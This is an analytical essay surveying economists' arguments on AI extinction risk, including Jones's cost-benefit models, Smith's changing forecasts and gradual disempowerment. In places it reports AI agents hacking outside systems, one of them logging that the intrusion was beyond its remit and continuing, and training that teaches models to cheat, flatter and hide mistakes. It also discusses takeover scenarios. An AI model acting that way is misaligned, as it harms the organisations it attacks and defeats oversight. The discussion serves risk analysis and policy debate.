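In the last row, Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries gain, although Freedonia is better at making everything. But the example assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. If Freedonia could take Sylvania and staff it with its own workers, they would make 75 hot dogs in 45 hours, and Freedonia would keep all of them, whereas trade saved it one hour. A real country might not have workers to spare, but an AI system could supply them by copying itself.

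Betty faced the same problem when she couldn't afford the rent on a field that Adam could farm much better. Smith reached the same limit when he considered horses, so he and Yudkowsky agree about the economics. They differ over what would stop the stronger party from taking the land. If Betty owns her field, the law protects her from Adam. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would be too powerful for any court to restrain. He compares it to the Europeans in America, for whom the land was worth more than trade with the people living on it.

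Taking things by force also uses resources, and may use more than trade would if the victims can fight back. Yudkowsky's reply to Ricardo therefore works only if humans would lose a conflict easily.

Optimists also argue that because an AI system would give up very little by sparing Earth, one that cared about people even slightly would have almost no reason to let them die. Yudkowsky grants this, and adds that such a system wouldn't even need a large solar system, because all the world's people could live on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He thinks the hard part is getting the system to care at all. Slight concern is presumably easier to instil than a full set of human values, though a system with only slight concern might keep only a few people alive.

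Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for a less ambitious AI that wanted only a few power stations, because they would regard an AI that did so little as a failure and build a more profitable one. This is persuasive about what companies will try to build, but an AI that does a lot of work need not have unlimited aims of its own.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained on the EconTalk podcast in 2023 that after some 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He wanted those who feared extinction to state their assumptions mathematically so that others could examine them. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes a prediction market on whether he would agree by 15 October that somebody had done so.

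Two people who both find each of the four steps fairly plausible can still reach very different conclusions. If someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 81 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is 6 per cent. The calculation doesn't show which probability is right for each step, and it leaves out catastrophes that don't involve a misaligned superintelligence.

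Several people have since produced the kind of model Cowen asked for. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* is aimed at sceptical economists. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published a game-theoretic model of companies racing to build AI, which Smith (2026) describes in *Roundup #89*. In their model, each company wants to stay ahead, but if AI becomes too powerful before safety research catches up, everyone may die. A company with a comfortable lead slows down until its rivals get close. Without a clear leader, companies have to slow down together, and each must be able to see that the others aren't cheating. If the risk is high enough, slowing down is the only rational choice.

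Smith warns that game theory was an unreliable guide during the Cold War, when small changes in the assumptions could reverse the best strategy. He adds that slowing AI development helps only if safety research is making progress. The model also takes the size of the danger as given and shows only what companies should do about it. Cowen's request was reasonable and has led to useful policy work, but no economic model can determine how training affects an AI system's aims.

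The lack of a model isn't evidence of safety either. Cowen has described AI's effects as radically uncertain, and the blogger Scott Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that people often go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" without noticing that the second doesn't follow from the first. If Cowen means only that nobody can calculate a trustworthy probability, Alexander's objection doesn't apply to him, but then Cowen can't say that the probability is low.

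### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's, debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project could produce such an AI. Hanson thought that useful intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which accumulate across many firms that copy and trade with one another. He therefore thought no single system was likely to get far enough ahead to take over.

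The speed of AI improvement matters to the rest of the argument. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the 2025 book, traces the book's basic story to blogs and mailing lists of 2005 to 2008. In that story, a sudden jump in the AI's abilities, called a "foom", distorts whatever values people have tried to give it. If AI improves over years instead, developers have more chances to discover that something has gone wrong.

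So far, Hanson has been right about the number of competitors, because several companies have systems of similar ability. The evidence on speed is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the recent arguments. The technology writer Ramez Naam says that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. But the research group METR examined Anthropic's records and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. An acceleration at one company falls far short of a takeover in a weekend, but it is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky predicted.

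Having many AI systems doesn't by itself make people safe. Native Americans faced several rival European powers and still lost their land. Competition among AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems cared about people or obeyed them, and were strong enough to restrain the others. People could also lose their influence gradually rather than in a sudden conflict.

### Smith's case for coexistence

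In December 2025 Smith thought a superintelligence would probably leave people alone. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) concedes that no law of the universe rules out extermination, but compares the book's message to advice never to do anything for the first time. People who reasoned that way might have thought agriculture too dangerous. Early in 2026, *Updated thoughts on AI risk* restates his argument that an AI able to control the physical world would also be intelligent enough to see that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expects the same of smarter AI.

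The comparison with rich countries is doubtful because they usually live in peace with countries that can hurt them or have something to sell. Smith himself likens a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans, and the settlers came from the richer societies. He also says that an AI could safely dispense with people once it controlled every stage of its production, from mines to chip factories and robots. It would then have the least to lose by breaking the peace.

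Smith has debated this with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI catastrophe. They disagreed over whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would change itself for the better. Such a system would presumably judge any change by the aims it already had, so if those aims were harmful, it might reject a change that removed them. Similarly, a father who loves his children wouldn't take a pill that made him stop loving them, however happy he would be afterwards. When Shapira interviewed him again, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith still said that a superintelligence would have "so little reason to kill us". He may be right, but in Yudkowsky's argument even a small reason is enough if the system has no reason to spare us.

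### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu has long thought that talk of superintelligence distracts from more important problems. In an undated article quoted by MIT News, he called AI "one of the gravest threats" humanity has faced, but mainly because it could undermine people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander objected to an earlier article of this kind, saying that present dangers don't rule out later ones.

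By September 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, and the heads of the leading laboratories were calling for slower progress. Acemoglu answers the extinction argument in an essay on these events, which appears in Norwegian as Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor...* (2026). Its full title means that we have built an engine without making sure the car can steer and brake. He writes that he sees a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering and brakes, while others see a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel.

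Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well on measurable targets, such as user satisfaction or the share of tasks it completes. These targets only roughly match what people want, so the model learns to cheat, flatter and hide its mistakes. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its log that breaking into outside systems was beyond its remit. It carried on because it couldn't complete the task otherwise and other agents were doing the same. Acemoglu also suspects that training one general model on many separate skills distorts its behaviour elsewhere in unpredictable ways. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and doubts that it will lead to superintelligence.

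Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in October. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he says that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about an AI that pursues a badly specified target by harmful means, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. The choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence is therefore false, because an AI could be both.

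Gans is right about this. Acemoglu's account of training is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it doesn't reliably give AI the aims its developers intend. He differs from them mainly in expecting the distortion to limit what AI can do. He describes today's AI as "a brittle house of cards", more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. Events since then have gone against him, at least in mathematics. In October the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would not settle the Riemann hypothesis until about 2050, but it did so within weeks. If training doesn't reliably give AI the intended aims, AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

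They also disagree about the remedy. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses and treat it like a man-made pathogen. Gans thinks this would stifle discovery and leave experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions". But societies have never had to manage a person who could make a million copies of himself. Dealing with problems as they arise is sensible for a chatbot that flatters its users, but it doesn't work for an accident that kills everyone, so Gans's approach depends on small accidents coming before large ones.

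### How Smith changed his mind

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Smith wrote that large language models wouldn't destroy the human race. They could only talk, he argued, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to destroy humanity. He now thinks he was right about chatbots but wrong about the technology behind them, because he hadn't foreseen agents that write and run software on their own. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier for models to learn because a program can test whether code works.

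This led Smith to think of new dangers. Software runs nearly every tractor and food-processing machine in rich countries, and AI will soon write most of it. If that software stopped working and people had forgotten how to write their own, they could starve. Smith doesn't rank this danger highest, because he expects there to be many competing AI systems, and people could ask one to repair the damage another had done.

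Smith is most worried about engineered pandemics. Killing people with robots would require an army of robots, which nobody has, but a disease spreads by itself. Causing a pandemic would require only a person who wanted to kill on a vast scale and an AI system able and willing to help. Smith calls such a system a genie, to distinguish it from a superintelligence with stable aims of its own, which he calls a god. He told Shapira that the genie is more dangerous and will probably come first. He considers this almost identical to Charles Jones's view that AI's dangers will arrive before its main benefits.

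In December 2025 Smith put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and he later said he would have put the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1 per cent. Early in 2026 he gave about 10 per cent for either extinction or collapse. The tenfold rise is therefore mostly about collapse, and he declined to say how likely humanity would be to recover from one. His method was rough. He asked several AI models, which began at about 1.5 per cent, and kept raising further dangers until they reached 10, so their answer may reflect his persistence as much as the risk. He then found that many forecasters in a 2023 study had also said about 10 per cent, though another large group had said about zero.

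Rogue AI agents make Smith less afraid. An agent that disobeys people might also disobey a terrorist, and its smaller misdeeds serve as a warning before something worse happens. Governments didn't watch fertiliser purchases closely until someone had used fertiliser in a bomb. The point about warnings is fair, but a warning helps only if people act on it, and they might not get a second chance after a pandemic.

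By December 2026 he was even more worried. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) calls the misuse of AI in biology the most pressing issue facing humanity. AI can also help with vaccines and early detection, but weaknesses in the human body are harder to fix than weaknesses in software. Some biologists disagree. Sam Rodriques thinks that people greatly overestimate the danger of AI-designed viruses, and that the medical benefits will be much larger. Kevin Esvelt of MIT replies that even if a biologist can't see how an attack could work, someone else might find a way.

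Smith and Naam put little trust in experts' reassurance, because experts have underestimated AI before. In one study, the median expert expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test in 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had paused development of its strongest models after some of them hacked government systems. In November, it published laboratory results showing that its GPT-6 models can design working proteins without specialised biology software. Smith and Naam admit, however, that defenders have some time, because testing an organism takes laboratory work, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof at once.

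Smith still doubts that AI will decide on its own to exterminate people, at least soon, because it will need people to do physical work for years. In November he added that the debate over an intelligence explosion was probably the wrong one. This fits his view that a terrorist with an obedient AI system could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion.

### Good jobs and a 10 per cent chance of disaster

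None of this forced Smith to give up his optimism about jobs. His argument from comparative advantage is about an economy in which people are alive, own the AI systems and decide how to use them. He can believe that most people would have well-paid work in that economy and still fear that something will destroy it. For example, someone who gives civilisation a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and good jobs an 80 per cent chance if it does, would put the overall chance of good jobs at 72 per cent.

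The extinction argument and the economists' answer to it both assume that AI does what people ask. Owners can direct AI to its most profitable uses, and leave other work to people, only if it obeys them. The same obedience makes AI dangerous when the person using it wants to do harm.

Smith's hopes for jobs fit less well with what he expects in the very long run. He has always believed that something more intelligent will eventually replace humanity or take charge of it, and in his happier version AI protects "a now-mostly-useless humanity". Mostly useless people are unlikely to have plentiful, well-paid jobs, and they may not own the AI systems either. His optimism about work makes most sense as a claim about the period before humanity is replaced or loses control.

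### How likely experts think it is

Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers also asked about the risk of extinction. Smith (2026) reports its results in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, along with a more recent estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The table sets them beside Smith's own figures and one from Geoffrey Hinton:

| Who | Date | Outcome | Probability |
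|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 2024 | Extinction or something similarly bad | 5–10% |
| AI researchers, average | 2024 | Extinction or something similarly bad | 15–20% |
| Hinton | April 2024 | "Existential threat" | More than 50% |
| Smith | December 2025 | Extinction | 0.1% |
| Smith | Early 2026 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | About 10% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

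The average in the survey is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the average 14. The figures within each row vary because the researchers worded the question in different ways, which suggests that many people don't have a settled number in mind. Hinton has also said that 10 per cent within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments.

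The survey's estimates are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. AI researchers know a lot about what their systems can do, but not necessarily about pandemics, wars or how institutions respond to danger. The survey also predates the agents that changed Smith's mind. Still, it shows that fear of extinction is common among people who know the technology well, and Jones takes such estimates seriously enough to ask how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk.

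## Charles Jones's cost-benefit models of extinction risk

Jones has written two papers that treat extinction as a cost to weigh against benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in a journal in 2024, examines how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build AI and examines how much society should spend to make it safer.

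### The largest acceptable risk

Suppose AI would raise growth in consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year, permanently, but might kill everyone at the moment of its launch. Call the probability of that *δ*. Let *U₀* be the total welfare of present and future people without AI, and *U₁* their welfare with AI if they survive. Extinction counts as zero. Expected welfare with AI is then *(1 − δ) × U₁*, and the largest acceptable risk is the one that makes this equal to *U₀*:

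*δ\* = 1 − U₀ / U₁*

If AI made the future a quarter better, *U₀/U₁* would be 0.8 and a risk of up to 20 per cent would be acceptable.

How much better AI makes the future depends on *θ*, the parameter from the interest-rate equation that measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. When *θ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When *θ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling.

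Jones uses the value of life to estimate how close people already are to that ceiling. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If *θ* is 2, a year of consuming *c* times today's amount then yields welfare of *7 − 1/c*. Welfare is 6 at today's consumption and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit, so the average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that consumption can bring.

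Jones gives each future year 2 per cent less weight than the one before. Half of that reflects the 1 per cent of people who die each year. Adding up all future years gives 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and 1 − 325/341.7 is 4.9 per cent. Jones's results for other cases are:

| *θ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
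| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *θ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on utility.

A simpler model in the same paper lets society switch AI off again. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth *g/δ* years of consumption, where *g* is growth with AI and *δ* is now the risk of extinction per year. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent, the limit is ten. A year of life is worth six years of consumption to Americans today, and with log utility it takes 40 years for that to rise to ten. Over that time consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit is five, which is below today's six, so Americans should never switch AI on. The model's advice is of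 little practical use while nobody knows the risk precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 2 per cent.

### Longer lives

The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones describes medical gains and extinction as "in the same units", because medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away. Unlike extra consumption, extra years also don't lose their value as people get richer. With *θ* at 2, halving the death rate raises the total for a surviving world from 341.7 to 458, and the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

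Giving more weight to the future can make this effect larger. In Jones's example, the number of births is fixed and the future is not discounted. Doubling the length of life then doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange.

In this reasoning, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards.

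It also assumes that only the dangerous AI can produce the medicine. Jones asks, in his August 2025 slides on the spending paper, whether developers could concentrate on narrow AI for uses such as medical research. If a safe, narrow system could halve the death rate, people would get the longer lives either way, and the dangerous system would offer only faster growth. With *θ* at 2, the acceptable risk would fall from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent.

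### What the answer depends on

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that people should accept far less risk. With *θ* at 1.5 and growth of 30 per cent a year, they put the highest acceptable risk at 0.28 per cent. But they don't base their welfare formula on the value of life. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, and that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If Jones's six is used and their other assumptions are unchanged, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 16 per cent. Their low figure therefore only weakly supports the view that almost no risk is acceptable.

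The evidence on *θ* conflicts. Growiec and Prettner cite studies that mostly put it above 1. In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead infers a *θ* between about 0.3 and 0.8 from how the value people place on their lives rises with income. At those values, welfare has no ceiling, and in Jones's model permanent growth of 10 per cent would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls a similar result for infinite consumption "unappealing", which is a reason to distrust the formula but does not show what *θ* is. All these estimates are based on people at ordinary incomes, and nobody knows how much people would value becoming 55 times richer.

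Jones also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who lost her wages to AI and owned no stocks would face the same risk of extinction without becoming richer, so only better medicine could make that risk worthwhile for her. If the gains did reach poor people, they would have the most reason to accept the risk, because extra consumption is worth most to them.

### Covid and the value of a life

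Jones's 2025 paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that comparable spending might be justified. He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

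Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. However, this is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, which no available measure would do.

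This calculation places no value on people who haven't been born. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments should reason the same way. Counting the vast number of possible future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such policies. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem and, they argue, would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

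Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They count a catastrophe as global if it kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so they multiply 1.85 per cent by five-ninths to get about 1 per cent. Slightly more than half of that risk comes from AI. They acknowledge that the assumption of constant risk is doubtful, because the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

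### How much to spend

A society is spending the right amount on safety when the last dollar does as much good there as it would if people consumed it. Jones turns this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones uses a deliberately low figure of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent, and the value of a life to be 180 times yearly consumption, since $10 million is about 180 times $56,000. The result is

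*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

An American who consumes $56,000 a year would therefore pay about $1,000 for safety. Spending 1 per cent more would cost another $10 and lower the risk by 0.01 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a life worth $10 million is also worth $10.

In Jones's full model, spending to reduce the risk has diminishing returns rather than fixed effectiveness. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP.

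Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Zero is best when even the first dollar saves too little life to justify its cost. In the baseline case, zero becomes best if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

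These recommendations look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in ten-year periods, the value of life is a tenth as large, and the best response to a 1 per cent risk is to spend nothing. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would be right for a 10 per cent risk, and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk.

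Those risks match the range of medians in the survey of AI researchers, though the survey wasn't limited to the next ten years. Someone who accepts the researchers' figures can therefore accept Jones's conclusion that society should spend a great deal to reduce the risk. But his stronger claim, that even a cautious estimate of 1 per cent justifies such spending, holds only if spending reduces the risk much more effectively than his baseline assumes.

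In his slides, Jones calls a smaller sum, $100 billion a year or a third of 1 per cent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is about $3,000 per American, which is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 to 0.97 per cent. At the baseline's effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. The spending is therefore justified only if the first projects are about three times as effective as the baseline assumes. They could be, since society can start with the most promising projects, but no one has shown that they would be.

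### Whether safety spending works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. To show why this matters, he imagines a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit and to delay AI development by no more than a year for safety work. In his scenario, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without safety research, so the research has to halve the risk nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computers to safety, which makes about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

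Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so his results are illustrative, but they show that extra time or money may achieve very little. Jones's simulations allow for this by varying effectiveness, though his range is also a guess.

Lashkari raises the related problem that it isn't clear what the money would buy. Most proposals for making AI safer also change how fast or in what way companies develop it, so society can't choose a safety budget separately from the pace of development. He puts total American investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending on safety alone is almost 16 times as much, and it is hard to see how there could be enough researchers and useful projects to absorb it within a few years.

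Lashkari also doubts the survey estimates of the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. However, doubt about the estimates does not necessarily justify spending less. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prepare for the worst plausible probability when nobody knows the true one. A planner who thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent would plan for 10 per cent.

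### Hurrying and waiting

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that halting progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Suppose humanity is in a stage of development with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18 per cent if the stage lasts 40 years, but about 10 per cent if faster progress shortens it to 20.

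Growth may also make people more careful. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an earlier essay by Aschenbrenner, who argues that richer people value their lives more and therefore spend more on safety. In his account, risk first rises with technology and then falls as this spending grows, so faster growth brings the decline sooner. In Jones's models, too, a year of life is worth more years of consumption as people get richer.

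This argument concerns state risk, the danger of living with technology that already exists. Transition risk is the danger of taking the next step, such as training a more powerful model. Taking the same steps sooner doesn't change the total transition risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). But if doing twice as many experiments in a year more than doubles that year's danger, faster growth makes the transition riskier. The growth rate that minimises total risk is then limited, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

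Whether slowing AI progress reduces the risk depends on which kind of risk is larger. If the main danger is that terrorists will use existing models to design a virus, stopping progress leaves that danger in place and may delay vaccines. If the main danger is that a company will train a superintelligence it can't control, faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control it. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is about all technology accelerating together, but a race that speeds up AI faster than the means of controlling it could increase the risk.

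A 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman shows, in Jones's summary, that delaying a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. For example, suppose a technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year but has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of permanent damage, and a year of study would show whether it is safe. Waiting costs $10 billion in lost benefits, while launching at once has an expected cost of $50 billion. If people could repair the damage for $20 billion, the expected cost of launching at once would be only $1 billion, and waiting wouldn't be worth it. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible damage, so the argument for waiting is strong if people can learn about the dangers in the meantime, but weaker if they can learn about them only by building the systems.

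*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post written for effective altruists, adds a pause to Jones's model. A six-month pause for safety research lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of the cases the post considers, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the benefits of growth. The pause helps when extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the research works well or society gives the future a lot of weight. The probable explanation is that people who gain more from growth would also run the AI for many more years, so a lower yearly risk is worth more to them, even though they lose more by waiting. The losses are at most about 0.4 per cent of the value of the future and the gains as much as 3.3 per cent, so someone unsure which case applies might favour a pause.

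### One planner or many companies

In both papers, Jones considers what a single decision-maker should do on everyone's behalf. Aschenbrenner's original model similarly treats safety policy as one choice by the whole world. Carl Shulman's main objection to that model, in a comment quoted on a forum page about *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was that companies and governments compete in practice.

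Competition changes the result because a company that slows down for safety bears the whole loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if one of the companies achieves AGI. In a large enough market, companies race even though each can expect to be worse off if it achieves AGI. The fact that a company joins the race is therefore not evidence that it thinks AGI is worth the risk.

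The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest little fear of existential risk. In Jones's model, someone with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth, while someone with *θ* at 3 would refuse any chance above 2 per cent. If the first runs the company and the second is typical of the public, the company will take a risk that most people would reject.

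Jones recognises that the risks AI laboratories create fall partly on other people. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also make rapid AI development more expensive, so it could help even if the research were less productive than he hopes. But if only one country taxed chips, it would slow its own companies, and foreign ones could overtake them.

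## Gradual disempowerment: losing jobs as a way of losing control

Economists who worry about wages and writers who worry about extinction are usually concerned with different outcomes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that losing jobs and wages could lead to extinction. In their account, people lose control because companies and governments stop needing them. This happens without any AI system rebelling, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks.

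### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because the institutions depend on human work and thought. A government that let its workers starve would soon have no taxes and no army, regardless of its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

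Culture also depends on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced, recommended and eventually consumed most media, a harmful ideology could survive with few human followers.

States don't look after people only because they depend on people's work. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers whom the government does need and who expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment is a poor guide to how a state would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

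### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. Firms produce coffee, for example, because people want it and have money to buy it, and most people get that money from work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes to the owners of AI instead, and firms start producing what those owners want.

Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI even if their managers would rather keep them. A company that has a person approve every investment may lose to one whose AI decides in seconds. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Students who expect AI to take over accounting soon have little reason to study it, so fewer people learn the skill and firms rely on AI sooner.

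Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. If household spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, households' share of spending would fall from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent, and nearly all production would serve other purposes.

In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, as Adam outbid Betty for her field. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that firms might stop supplying human necessities because human customers had become such a small part of the market. This second mechanism is doubtful on its own, because households in the example still spend twice as much as before, and a farmer can make a good living selling to them however large the rest of the economy is. The danger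 comes from competition for resources, or from incomes that fall outright.

### The state

Governments need citizens' taxes, and educated, healthy citizens pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, building a new school would add little to revenue, and the government would have more reason to please the companies than to please parents.

Rulers also need soldiers and police. Troops ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, especially if their relatives are in it, whereas autonomous weapons that worked as intended would fire. AI surveillance might also let a government break up a protest before it began. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, cites bronze weapons as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have these weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population,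 and power then spread more widely. AI weapons would concentrate power as bronze did if a few people controlled the chips.

The law protects people partly because people write, interpret and enforce it. If AI systems drafted statutes that only other AI systems could understand, citizens would need an AI system to explain their rights. Elections could continue, but a government would face weaker consequences for ignoring the results. A country that kept people in charge on principle might also fall behind its military rivals.

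### How each weakens the other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people's interests as well as for them. Governments can correct the economy by regulating markets and taxing the rich, but companies can also use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did. Workers whom AI has replaced have less to give to political campaigns and can't threaten to strike. The companies that replaced them have more money to lobby for lower taxes and looser rules, which would make it cheaper to replace more workers.

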